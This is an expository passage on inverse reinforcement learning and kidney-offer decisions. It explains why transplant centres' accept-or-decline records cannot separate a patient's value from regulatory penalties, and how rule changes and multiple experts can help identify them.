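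In a simplified case, a patient receives two offers a year, all of similar kidneys, and refuses 75% of them. Each offer then has an expected gain of 0.149. Agarwal and colleagues use a discount rate of 5% a year and estimate that the average patient has a 16% yearly rate of leaving the list without a deceased donor's kidney. If nothing changes over time, $V = 2 \times 0.149/0.21 = 1.42$, and $\Gamma = 1.42 - 0.67 = 0.75$. The kidney is therefore worth 0.75 units more to the patient than never accepting one, even though the patient refuses most offers. A model that left out future offers would give the kidney a value of −0.67.

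Kang's proof that the economists' model is equivalent to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning requires the unpredictable part to follow a Gumbel distribution, which gives the expected gain from an offer the simpler form $-\ln P$. Agarwal and colleagues use a different distribution, so their model is not identical to the machine-learning one, but it uses refusals in the same way.

Researchers can't estimate every part of the model from refusals. Agarwal and colleagues had to assume the discount rate, though doubling it changed their results little. They also had to choose a zero point, and measured every value relative to declining all offers. They prove that this choice doesn't affect their comparisons between ranking rules, as long as the value of declining everything stays the same.

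Agarwal and colleagues allow for donor quality that surgeons can see but the model's variables omit. Most donors have two kidneys, so if one kidney being accepted early predicts that the other will be too, the donor probably had some good quality that the data didn't record. This hidden quality varied about as much as the unpredictable part of a patient's valuation. Zhang would attribute some of this pattern to surgeons copying one another, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that surgeons had much more detailed donor information by 2010 than in Zhang's 2002 data, and so had less reason to learn from one another's refusals.

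The estimates are medically plausible. To make values comparable between patients, Agarwal and colleagues express the value of an offer as the percentage increase in donor supply that would help the patient equally. For a 40-year-old, one offer of a kidney from a donor aged 18 to 34 is worth a 1.77% increase, and one from a donor aged 50 or over is worth 0.14%. For a 70-year-old, the figures are 5.37% and 1.91%. The value falls by a larger proportion for the younger patient when the donor is older, which makes sense because younger patients need a kidney to last longer.

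Agarwal and colleagues then used these values to design better waiting lists. One ranking would raise patients' average welfare as much as an 18.2% increase in donors would, and reduce organ non-use by 7.2%.

### What the values mean if surgeons have other aims

These estimates measure patients' welfare only if the surgeon is a faithful agent, choosing as the patient would with the same knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues state this condition in a footnote about who decides, and support it by pointing out that New York had ten transplant hospitals and many surgeons. This limits the risk that a surgeon will decline a kidney for one patient in order to help another.

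The interests of a patient and a centre may still conflict. CMS could threaten a centre's Medicare approval throughout the years the study covers, but the value of a kidney in the model depends only on the patient, the donor and the time spent waiting. Ng's evidence against the assumption comes from centres near the CMS threshold and doesn't show how much the conflict affected decisions in New York.

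Suppose accepting a kidney does an expected harm $c$ to the centre, in the same units as $\Gamma$. This might be the added risk of a citation multiplied by the harm a citation would do. A centre that weighs this harm against the patient's gain accepts when $\Gamma - c + \varepsilon$ exceeds its own value of waiting. The calculation above then gives $\Gamma - c$ as the patient's value.

The simplified patient, with two offers a year, shows how misleading this can be. Let each kidney really be worth 1.25 to the patient.

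| Cost to the centre | Recovered value | True value to the patient | Share of these kidneys refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.25 | 70% |
| 0.5 for every kidney | 0.75 | 1.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 for one rare kind of kidney only | 0.75 | 1.25 | 85% |

A cost that applies to every kidney reduces the recovered value by 40% but hardly changes refusals, because the centre can't avoid it by waiting for the next kidney. If the cost applies only to a rare kind of kidney, waiting does help the centre avoid it, so refusals of that kind rise much more. The recovered value is the same in both cases. The estimate of what patients gain can therefore be very wrong even when refusals rise only modestly.

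Some of Agarwal and colleagues' results would hold despite this error, though their conclusions about welfare are less secure. If the ranking changes but the cost to the centre does not, the centre will keep behaving as if the kidney were worth $\Gamma - c$, so the model can still predict which kidneys centres will accept, how long patients will wait and how many kidneys will go unused.

One benchmark in Agarwal and colleagues' study is a waiting list that puts the newest patients first. Declining an offer means falling behind later arrivals, so patients become less choosy. Non-use of kidneys falls by about 25%, but estimated welfare drops by as much as it would if half the donors disappeared, because patients accept kidneys that are poor matches according to the model. If some of the original refusals protected the centre rather than the patient, some of those kidneys were better for patients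 than the model's estimates imply, and the estimated loss is probably too large.

IOTA's payments could instead make $c$ negative, and the same calculation would then overstate what a kidney is worth to the patient. If a faithful surgeon has mistaken beliefs, the recovered value will reflect them.

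## Why choices alone do not separate values from incentives

In the simplified example of a patient with two offers a year, a hidden cost to the centre took 40% off the recovered value of a kidney. One might hope that a longer record or a better algorithm would expose the cost. Under four assumptions, which fit most of the transplant studies reasonably well, no amount of data can do so:

1. A centre chooses, with some noise, according to the sum of what the kidney is worth to the patient and what it costs the institution, with the cost counted as a negative.
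2. The cost depends on the same recorded features of the donor and patient as the value does.
3. The learner sees only those features and the centre's answers.
4. All the answers come from one incentive regime.

It follows that the answers can reveal the sum but not its two parts. To see this, write $x$ for the recorded features of an offer, $v(x)$ for the patient's value and $c(x)$ for the size of the institution's cost. With the reward for declining set to zero, the logistic form gives

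$$P(\text{accept} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[v(x)-c(x)]}}$$

Adding any function $h(x)$ to both the value and the cost leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the probability of acceptance for each kind of offer doesn't change either. With unlimited data the learner would know these probabilities exactly, but every choice of $h$ would still fit them.

Setting $h=-c$ describes a centre that feels no institutional pressure and thinks its patients gain only $v-c$, while $h=-v$ describes one that gives no weight to its patients. Accounting for future offers doesn't separate values from incentives either, because the long-term value $Q$ depends on the same difference in every period.

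### Two centres with the same answers

Suppose surgeons at Centre One think a kidney from a 60-year-old donor is worth +1.0 to a typical patient. The kidney adds 0.10 to the risk of graft failure within a year, and the centre puts a weight of 15 on that added risk because of how regulators grade the centre. The net reward for accepting is $1.0 - 15 \times 0.10 = -0.5$. Centre Two ignores its grades, but its surgeons value the kidney at −0.5 because they think the patient would be worse off with it. With the same net reward, both centres accept about 38% of such kidneys.

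If the centres gave the same answer for only one kind of kidney, the match might be a coincidence, and a learner with a varied record might be able to tell them apart by their other answers. But suppose that the added risk is zero for a 40-year-old donor and rises by 0.005 with each further year of age, while the value Centre One sees for the patient falls by 0.02 a year.

| Donor's age | Centre One: value to patient | Centre One: cost to institution | Centre Two: value to patient | Net reward at both | Share accepted at both |
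|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 80% |
| 50 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 38% |
| 70 | 0.80 | 2.25 | −1.45 | −1.45 | 19% |

An inverse method would learn the same reward function for both centres, with a weight of −0.095 on each year of the donor's age. At Centre Two, the whole weight reflects what the surgeons believe about their patients. At Centre One, it is the sum of −0.02 for the patient and $-15 \times 0.005 = -0.075$ for the institution, so nearly four-fifths of it comes from the performance measure.

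The same thing happens to every feature that predicts early failure. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ in the patient's value and raises the failure risk by $g_j$, and the centre puts a weight of $\lambda$ on that risk, the learned weight is

$$\rho_j = w_j - \lambda g_j$$

Long cold storage and a donor's diabetes would each pick up a share of the penalty in proportion to the risk they add.

Adding the predicted failure risk to the data as a separate feature wouldn't solve the problem. A failed graft harms the patient as well as the institution, so the weight on that feature would combine both losses. If Centre Two's surgeons are wrong about older kidneys, their beliefs are another unknown.

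### How far the assumptions hold

Acceptance data can't refute the assumption that centres weigh value against cost, because any acceptance probability between 0 and 1 is the logistic function of some net reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and machine-learning methods, makes a similar point about decisions that unfold over time. If the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of how often the expert takes it, that reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly and makes it optimal, but it generally differs from the expert's true reward.

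A centre might refuse every kidney above a certain risk whenever it is close to being cited, without weighing anything. The method would still return a net reward, but there would be no weight of 15 to find. The learner is therefore usually worse off if centres do not weigh considerations as assumed.

Values and incentives may be easier to separate if the incentive depends on something that the patient's value doesn't. This might be the centre's distance from a citation, which Ng reconstructed for each offer. If two offers are alike except for that distance, a difference in the centre's answers could reveal a change in the incentive, though someone would still have to say at what distance the incentive is zero.

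The 2007 rules also ignored kidneys that failed after the first year, which left the opposite gap. A feature that predicted only late failure would change the value to the patient without changing the institution's incentive. Suppose such a feature showed that Centre One gives 0.4 points for each extra year of expected kidney life, and that an early failure takes ten years from a patient. Avoiding early failure would then be worth 4 points to the patient. If donor age matters only because it raises the risk of early failure, the learned weight on that risk is $0.095/0.005 = 19$, which leaves 15 points for the institution. This calculation assumes that surgeons care as much about a year lost early as a year lost late, and it needs a feature that may be hard to find.

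The assumption that the learner sees only features and answers can fail in two ways. The learner may have more evidence, such as the reasons that surgeons give or the patients' outcomes. Or the surgeon may have seen something that the learner can't, which makes values and incentives even harder to separate. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such hidden information generally confounds the record, meaning that it affects the expert's choices in ways that the learner can mistake for the effects of recorded features.

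The same work describes a common way around non-identifiability, which is to assume that the expert performs satisfactorily. For organ offers, this presupposes the answer, because judging the expert satisfactory requires first choosing a standard. A centre with excellent survival figures may perform well by the regulator's measure and badly by the standard of the patients it turned down.

Finally, the data may come from periods with different penalties. If the learner ignores the dates, the mixture only makes the learned reward harder to interpret. Suppose that half of Centre One's answers about 60-year-old donors come from a period when the weight on added risk was 15 and half from a period when it was zero. The centre accepted 38% of these kidneys with the penalty and 73% without it, or 55% overall, so the learned reward is about +0.2, which is neither the patient's value of +1.0 nor the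 net reward under the penalty. If the learner uses the dates, the change in the penalty provides evidence about its size.

### Even the sum needs an assumption

So far the reward for declining has been zero by definition. This is harmless when each decision stands alone, because a penalty of 0.5 for declining has the same effect as a bonus of 0.5 for accepting. But the choice of zero point matters when one decision affects later ones.

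Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised the general problem in the 2000 paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning. (This is not the Ng who studied the 2007 rules, an economist.) They assumed that the expert behaves optimally and asked which rewards would make the observed behaviour optimal. Usually many rewards would. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

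The exponential choice formula rules out that answer, since an expert with no preferences would accept half of all offers, but it leaves other answers possible. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that exactly two kinds of change to a reward function are undetectable from such choices, even with unlimited data.

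One kind shifts reward between the present and the future. If $h(s)$ is any function of the situation, the expert makes the same choices under the reward

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

as under $r(s,a)$. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for a transplant and nothing for time on dialysis. Another gives nothing for a transplant and takes away 0.05 points for each period on dialysis. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, dialysis that never ends costs $0.05/(1-0.95) = 1$ point. Provided that nobody dies waiting, the two functions lead to the same answer to every offer, although one describes transplants as good and the other describes dialysis as bad.

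The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose each period on dialysis carries a 10% risk of death, and death scores zero under both functions. Under the first, a transplant is still 1 point better than endless dialysis. Under the second, the total penalty for dialysis is now only $0.05/(1-0.95 \times 0.9) = 0.34$ points, because patients spend less time on it. A system using the second function could therefore favor transplants less because dialysis had become more dangerous.

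Rawat and Rust say that fixing the reward of one action in advance, which Kang calls the anchor-action assumption, is "far from innocuous". If the fixed value is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict behaviour in new circumstances. For kidney offers, the natural action to fix is declining, but declining means more dialysis, which is surely not worth the same to every patient.

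The other undetectable change moves reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose a kidney has a 10% chance of failing. One surgeon scores a success at +1 and a failure at −14, which averages −0.5. Another scores accepting the kidney at −0.5 whatever happens. Both accept 38% of the time. If better care halved the risk of failure, the first surgeon's average would rise to +0.25 and their acceptance rate to 56%, while the second surgeon's rate would stay at 38%.

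Skalse and colleagues prove that, because of this ambiguity, a learned reward can take almost any value wherever an action's consequences have changed. Their proof allows the score for a failure to differ from one kidney to the next. If the score were the same for every kidney, decisions about kidneys with different risks would determine it. But that is again an assumption, and even a correct score would not show whose loss it measured.

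### Pressure as a kind of irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) reach a more general conclusion in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by modelling a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both. If nothing is known about the planner, any reward function fits, because some planner always turns it into the observed behaviour.

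Institutional pressure can play the part of the planner. Treat the patient's value as the reward, and the pressure as whatever turns it into the centre's answers. For any patient value one cares to name, the cost

$$c(x) = v(x) - \log\frac{P(\text{accept}\mid x)}{1-P(\text{accept}\mid x)}$$

reproduces the record exactly.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't work out what a person wants from their behaviour by choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do. Among the simplest explanations of any behaviour are three absurd ones. In the first, the person has no preferences and just behaves that way. In the second, the person's only goal is to do exactly what they did. In the third, the person hates doing exactly what they did and always picks the worst option. For any sensible explanation, there is also one about as simple in which the person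 wants the opposite and is bad at getting it.

If we prefer simpler explanations of how surgeons respond to organ offers, we'll drop either the cost or the patient's value. We're then left with either the faithful surgeon of Agarwal and colleagues, who considers only the patient's value, or a surgeon who considers only the institution. Both explanations use one function, but the true one may need two. In that case, preferring simplicity would lead us to rank both above the true explanation and wouldn't help us choose between them.

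People can rule out some of the explanations the theorem allows, because they know things about surgeons that don't come from the accept-or-decline record. Nobody seriously believes that surgeons are trying to harm their patients and failing, and the rules that create the pressure are public. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They also conjecture that the explanations we would endorse are much more complicated than the absurd ones, and support this with informal arguments.

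### Small errors in the model of the expert

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong a model of the expert can be before the learned reward becomes misleading. They required the learned reward to rank all possible ways of behaving as the true reward does. Under the exponential choice formula, the only thing the learner can be wrong about is how noisy the expert is, because that error only stretches or shrinks the reward.

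A learner that ignores institutional cost treats $v-c$ as though it were $v$. By this standard, the mistake is harmless only if the cost has the same effect as extra noise, for example by removing the same fraction of every kidney's value. But the fraction of the patient's value that Centre One's cost removes rises from 63% when the donor is 50 to 150% when the donor is 60. At 60, $v-c$ is therefore negative, and the centre has reason to refuse a kidney that would benefit the patient.

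Skalse and Abate also prove that, in the worst case, two experts who behave almost identically can have opposite rewards, and a tiny mistake about the discount factor can make the learned reward badly wrong. The proof about similar experts uses rewards close to zero, as with one centre that accepts 51% of kidneys and another that accepts 49%, and Skalse and Abate grant that such cases may be rare. Agarwal and colleagues doubled their discount rate and found little change, presumably because they restricted how values could depend on features. Some learned rewards may still be right, but the theorems mean that a good fit to the experts' decisions guarantees very little.

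In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how a wrong model can mislead. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. They used a method that inferred her preferences from her behaviour, assuming she was rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task. A second method, which allowed for a tendency to procrastinate, never reached that conclusion. Someone who watched a centre decline 25 kidneys for the same patient might similarly conclude that the centre saw little value in transplanting her.

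Another example from the same source shows why accurate predictions are poor evidence about motives. Someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get every day right, but small errors elsewhere in it could easily make it wrong on more than one day, and so less accurate overall. The same problem arises with a centre that only occasionally comes close to a citation. A model that ignored the citation would be wrong about the centre's reasons, but it would lose so little accuracy that it might still score higher on a standard test than a model that included it.

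Steinhardt and Evans argue that even unlimited observation in new circumstances may not reveal what someone values. Their example is a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment for addiction existed. An inverse method would infer that he values smoking, but a friend who knew about addiction might not. A centre that became cautious under the 2007 rules might likewise stay cautious out of habit after the penalty ended.

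### Measuring how much the record leaves out

The surgeon on call knows things that the database doesn't record, such as how the kidney looks and what the mood was at the last meeting about the centre's statistics. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how much the record omits.

In Benac and colleagues' motivating example, doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the data omit blood pressure, a standard inverse method gives the result that B is better and that the doctors make a mistake 25% of the time. But the doctors may have made no mistakes. The data fit both accounts, and Benac and colleagues say the choice between them depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors more. They trust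 the doctors, so their method looks for the smallest amount of missing information that would make the recorded decisions look optimal.

The method has two phases. The first is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which finds one reward function, $\bar r$, for everybody. The second keeps that function fixed and adds an adjustment for each sequence of decisions $n$, such as one patient's stay in hospital:

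$$r(z_n,x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}$$

Each $\mu_k$ is a point in the space of recorded features, and $\kappa$ is a bell-shaped function that fades with distance from that point, so each adjustment affects only situations near it. The numbers $z_{n,k,a}$ are the amounts by which the reward for action $a$ is raised or lowered near $\mu_k$. A penalty keeps these numbers small. The measure of missing information is the sum of their absolute values, averaged over all sequences.

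Benac and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, on a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, and on real intensive care records. In the navigation tasks, an agent turns left or right at certain places based on information the learner can't see. In the simulator and the hospital data, the researchers hid some of the recorded features and checked whether the measure rose.

| Task | What the learner could see or lacked | Actions matched by standard method | Actions matched after adjustment | Size of adjustment |
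|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One hidden fact, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | One hidden fact, two turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two hidden facts, two turns | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | All features except one weak predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
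| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

(The navigation figures count only the places where the hidden information mattered.)

The adjustment is larger when more useful information is missing. One hidden fact requires about the same adjustment whether it governs one turn or two, and two hidden facts require more than twice as much. In the intensive care case, doctors chose between fluids, a drug to raise blood pressure, both or neither. Adding weak predictors to the data hardly changed the adjustment, while adding all the recorded features cut it by more than half.

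The improved match with the experts' actions is less impressive, because the method fits each adjustment to the same decisions it then has to match. It has plenty of freedom to do so. In the chemotherapy task, it can use 20 numbers to fit 30 yes-or-no decisions, although the penalty pushes many of those numbers towards zero. The method also counts real inconsistency as missing information, so if two doctors disagree about identical patients for no good reason, it will infer that they saw different information.

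For organ offers, the method could detect some institutional pressure. Suppose the penalty influenced Centre One only when it was close to a citation, and the data didn't record how close it was. The centre would then accept some kidneys and decline similar ones at other times. The adjustments would be larger when it was near a citation, and an analyst could look into why. But an analyst who accepted the method's premise that experts can be trusted might mistake the missing information, the centre's standing with its regulator, for clinical knowledge.

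The method would not detect a constant penalty. The penalty depends on features that the data contain, so the first phase would include it in the common reward. Centres One and Two produce answers with the same probabilities, so apart from chance the method would find the same amount of missing information at both. A small adjustment can therefore mean that the data contain everything the surgeons responded to, but it does not show that they responded to the patient's interest.

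### A system that inherits the penalty

If a developer trains a system on Centre One's answers and uses it to decide on offers, the system will decline kidneys as though it could lose Medicare approval, even though it has none to lose. It will do this because the penalty is now part of its weight on donor age, and the developer has no separate term to delete.

A system that acts on the learned reward may decline more kidneys from older donors than the surgeons did. Centre One accepted 38% of kidneys from 60-year-old donors because its choices were noisy. The learned reward reaches zero at a donor age of about 55, so a system that always picks the option with the higher reward would refuse every kidney from an older donor, including those that Centre One's surgeons thought would help their patients. At Centre Two, the same system would apply the surgeons' judgement more consistently than they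 did.

Many uses of a learned reward, however, don't require separating values from incentives. An OPO with a kidney to place may want to know which centres are likely to accept it, and for that it doesn't matter whether a centre declines out of concern for the patient or for its statistics. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Skalse and Abate likewise accept that building a system only to imitate an expert doesn't require identifying the expert's true intentions.

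Separating values from incentives is also unnecessary when the person who chooses lives with the result. If a driver avoids a road because of its toll, a system that advises drivers should count the toll too. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Google researchers learned from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

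The reply even applies to some changes in circumstances. Rawat and Rust point to work showing that certain predictions about new conditions hold for every reward that fits the old data. A new ranking of patients might allow such predictions if it left the costs to centres unchanged. But the reply doesn't cover a change in the penalty itself. Penalties for American kidney centres have changed several times, and the terms of IOTA changed only a year after the trial began.

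An accurate prediction of what a centre will do can still be bad advice. A forecast that the centre will probably decline a kidney from a 60-year-old donor is equally accurate at both centres. If someone treats that forecast as a recommendation to decline, the recommendation would be sound at Centre Two, provided the surgeons there are right about their patients. At Centre One, the patient would lose a kidney that her own surgeons thought she should have.

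## Separating the two by changes and differences in incentives

Centre One and Centre Two behave identically only while the penalty for failed grafts stays the same. If the regulator changes the penalty but the surgeons' view of how much a kidney helps a patient does not change, the two centres should start to respond differently to the same offers. The size of the change in each centre's decisions indicates how much of its reluctance came from the penalty.

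Suppose the regulator halves the penalty, so that the weight Centre One puts on added failure risk falls from 15 to 7.5. The centre's net reward for accepting a kidney from a 60-year-old donor rises from −0.5 to $1.0 - 7.5 \times 0.10 = 0.25$, and it accepts 56% of these kidneys instead of 38%. Centre Two's acceptance rate stays the same because it ignores the penalty.

| Donor's age | Both centres, full penalty | Centre One, half penalty | Centre Two, half penalty |
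|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50 | 61% | 70% | 61% |
| 60 | 38% | 56% | 38% |
| 70 | 19% | 42% | 19% |

Centre One's reaction, measured in log-odds, grows with the donor's age because the added risk of failure also grows. This pattern is evidence that Centre One didn't simply hire a bolder surgeon, since it would then probably have accepted more kidneys from 40-year-old donors too.

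### Solving for the value and the penalty

Under the logistic formula, the net reward equals the log-odds of acceptance, $L = \log[P/(1-P)]$. Let $v$ be the value to the patient, $c$ the cost to the institution before the change, and $k$ the fraction of that cost that remains afterwards. The two periods give two equations:

$$L_{\text{before}} = v - c, \qquad L_{\text{after}} = v - kc$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the value, which leaves

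$$c = \frac{L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}}{1-k}, \qquad v = L_{\text{before}} + c$$

For Centre One and a 60-year-old donor, $c = (0.25 + 0.5)/0.5 = 1.5$ and $v = -0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0$, which are the true figures. For Centre Two the log-odds do not change, so $c = 0$ and $v = -0.5$.

The solution depends on $k$, which has to describe the change as the centre perceived it. Here is what an analyst would conclude from the same rise from 38% to 56% under different assumptions:

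| Share of the penalty that the centre thinks remains | Cost before the change | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A quarter | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Half | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Three-quarters | 3.00 | 2.50 |

The centre's answers aren't enough to determine which row is right. Adding more kinds of kidney doesn't help, because each brings two new equations and two new unknowns. A third period with another penalty doesn't help either, because one can always add a fixed share of the cost to the value and raise the penalty in every period to compensate. A period in which the centre felt no penalty would be enough, because the log-odds in that period equal the value.

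Even if $k$ is unknown, the value is at least $L_{\text{after}}$, or 0.25, as long as the regulator weakened the penalty and did not turn it into a bonus. So Centre One's surgeons do think these kidneys help their patients. Centre Two's lack of reaction is more ambiguous, because a centre that had never heard about the change would not react either.

For a real rule, $k$ can differ greatly between centres. When CMS raised its condition-level threshold from 1.5 to 1.85 in 2016, a centre with 10 expected failures could be cited at 19 failures instead of 16. Suppose a kidney carries a small risk that the CMS model doesn't count. Under the simple Poisson model, the amount this risk adds to the chance of a citation fell by 80% at a centre with average results, but by only 31% at a centre whose true failure rate was one and a half times the national rate. So $k$ is about 0.20 at the first centre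 and 0.69 at the second. Both figures assume that someone at the centre did this calculation.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the idea a general form. They divide a person's reward into an intrinsic part, $\theta$, which is the same in every task, and a task-specific part, $R$, which changes and which the observer knows. The person maximises $\theta + R$. If the observer can choose $R$, a simple search finds $\theta$. For organ offers, this would mean attaching a known bonus or penalty to acceptance and seeing whether the centre's answer flips. If the value lies somewhere between −1 and 1, each answer halves the remaining range, so eight answers locate it to within 0.01. (Their experts always choose the better option, so a real centre, which sometimes doesn't, would have to give more answers.)

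Amin and colleagues show that an observer who can't choose the tasks has no general guarantee of finding $\theta$. If the tasks never change, for example, the problem is the same as with a single task. Researchers who study transplant centres are in this position, because regulators choose the rules for their own reasons. The theory also assumes that the observer knows $R$ in the same units as $\theta$, which these researchers don't.

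### What else changed when the rules did

The calculation attributes the whole change in behaviour to the penalty. This is right only if the organs on offer, the patients, the technology, the allocation rules and the surgeons' values stayed the same, and if the centres did not react before the change in the penalty took effect.

Small violations matter because dividing by $1-k$ magnifies them. Suppose the penalty halves and new research also raises the value that Centre One's surgeons see in these kidneys by 0.3. The calculation then gives a cost of 2.1 instead of 1.5, and a value of 1.6 instead of 1.0.

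The organs on offer have changed steadily for decades. According to *Cost-Effectiveness of Acceptable-Quality Deceased Donor Kidneys for Transplant in Older Candidates* (2026), non-use in the United States rose from 5.1% of recovered kidneys in 1988 to 24.6% in 2021. Sharif cites an analysis that attributes more than 80% of the rise up to 2015 to a broader pool of donors. Comparing national non-use before and after a rule change would therefore mix the rule's effect with this trend. The share of kidney recipients over 60 also rose, from 22% in 2004 to 32% in 2017 (Aubert, Reese and colleagues, *Disparities in Acceptance of Deceased Donor Kidneys*, 2019), and an older patient may have more to gain from taking an older kidney soon.

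The end of the CMS outcome requirement in 2019 is a weaker test than it first appears, because other changes followed it closely. Chiang, Eagleson and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Center-level Aggressiveness in Transplanting Suboptimal, Deceased Donor Kidneys*, point out that the Covid-19 pandemic substantially altered centres' behaviour in 2020. In March 2021 a new allocation policy gave priority to candidates listed within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital. Centres can also now use a filter to avoid receiving certain offers, and these offers appear in the record as bypasses instead of refusals. CMS published its final rule at the end of September 2019, so only a few months of data are free of these changes. Some penalty also remained, because the OPTN kept its survival measure.

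Surgeons' beliefs about the kidneys changed too. Chiang and colleagues cite a growing body of research showing good outcomes with kidneys from donors who were over 70, had hepatitis C or had acute kidney injury. A surgeon who accepted more of these kidneys after 2019 because of that research would look like one who had previously declined them out of fear of CMS.

If centres change their behaviour before a new measure takes effect, a before-and-after comparison usually makes the penalty look too small. The OPTN board approved the offer acceptance ratio in December 2021, but it didn't take effect until July 2023. A centre that began accepting more kidneys in 2022 to prepare for it would have raised its "before" acceptance rate, making the measure's effect look smaller.

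Ng's comparison of threatened and safe centres under the 2007 rules handles these problems better. A new drug or allocation rule that affected all centres equally would cancel out, and the groups' similar trends before the rules suggest that the threatened centres didn't react early. Ng estimates that acceptance at centres at the threshold fell by 6.1 percentage points, from an average rate of about 28%, which is roughly 0.33 points of log-odds. If the safe centres felt no threat, this is about the size of the penalty that the CMS rule added for a centre at the threshold, for a typical offer to one of the first two patients. We still can't infer the value to the patient, because the OPTN's peer reviewers were already grading centres before 2007, so the earlier decisions also reflect a penalty.

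IOTA has two further advantages. CMS chose the hospitals by randomly sampling territories, so comparing them with the hospitals it didn't choose should remove the effect of national trends. CMS also states the programme's incentives in dollars.

However, a new payment doesn't by itself reveal the size of an old penalty. Suppose a payment worth $7,500 per acceptance raised Centre One's acceptance of kidneys from 60-year-old donors from 38% to 44%. The log-odds would have risen by 0.25, so one point of log-odds would be worth $30,000 to the centre. The original log-odds of −0.5 would still combine the value and the penalty. Separating them would also require a dollar figure for the penalty. If each acceptance added half a percentage point to the risk of losing a programme worth $9 million, the penalty would be $45,000, or 1.5 points. This assumes that the centre treats a small risk of closure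 like an ordinary expense, which seems doubtful given how much some centres feared closure.

### Values that adapt to the incentive

A penalty that lasts for years may change what surgeons believe. A centre that avoids older kidneys to protect its statistics will write protocols that exclude them and train new surgeons who have never used them. Eventually its surgeons may sincerely think that these kidneys are bad for patients.

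Suppose that Centre One's surgeons absorb most of the penalty in this way. The value they see in a kidney from a 60-year-old donor falls from 1.0 to 0, and the weight they consciously give the penalty falls from 1.5 to 0.5. They still accept 38%. When the regulator halves the penalty, acceptance rises only to 44%, and the calculation gives a value of 0 and a weight of 0.5. This correctly describes the surgeons as they are now, but it doesn't show that they would have valued the kidney at 1.0 if the penalty had never existed.

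Studying the introduction of a penalty avoids some of this problem because surgeons have had no time to absorb it, so the introduction of the 2007 rules is probably better evidence than their withdrawal in 2019. After a withdrawal, researchers could look for a slow rise in acceptance as surgeons gain experience with older kidneys or retire. But other things have more time to change during a longer study. Between 2004 and 2014, the average risk score of the kidneys that French surgeons transplanted rose by about a quarter, which Aubert and colleagues describe as a response to the shortage of organs. Anyone comparing two periods that far apart could easily mistake such a shift for the effect of a rule.

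### Several experts who share one reward

Machine-learning researchers have also studied what a learner gains by watching an expert in more than one environment, or several experts in different ones. Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why a learner can't find the true reward in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Some reward functions are the same incentives in different units, like prices in dollars and in cents, so experiments can't distinguish them and don't need to. Others differ in substance but produce the same behaviour in the environment where the learner watched. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose the environments can remove this second kind of ambiguity with a small number of experiments.

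Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when two experts are enough. With one expert, for any function $V(s)$ that a learner cares to choose, there is a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly:

$$r(s,a) = \log P(a \mid s) + V(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$$

This leaves one free number for each situation. If a second expert has the same reward but faces different odds of what happens next, the formula must give the same $r$ when we use the second expert's choices, odds and $V$. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for every combination of situation and action. With $n$ situations there are $2n$ unknowns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank $2n-1$, which a computer can check.

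Comparing two centres with the same aims but different death rates on dialysis could show whether their reward gives transplants a positive value or dialysis a negative one.

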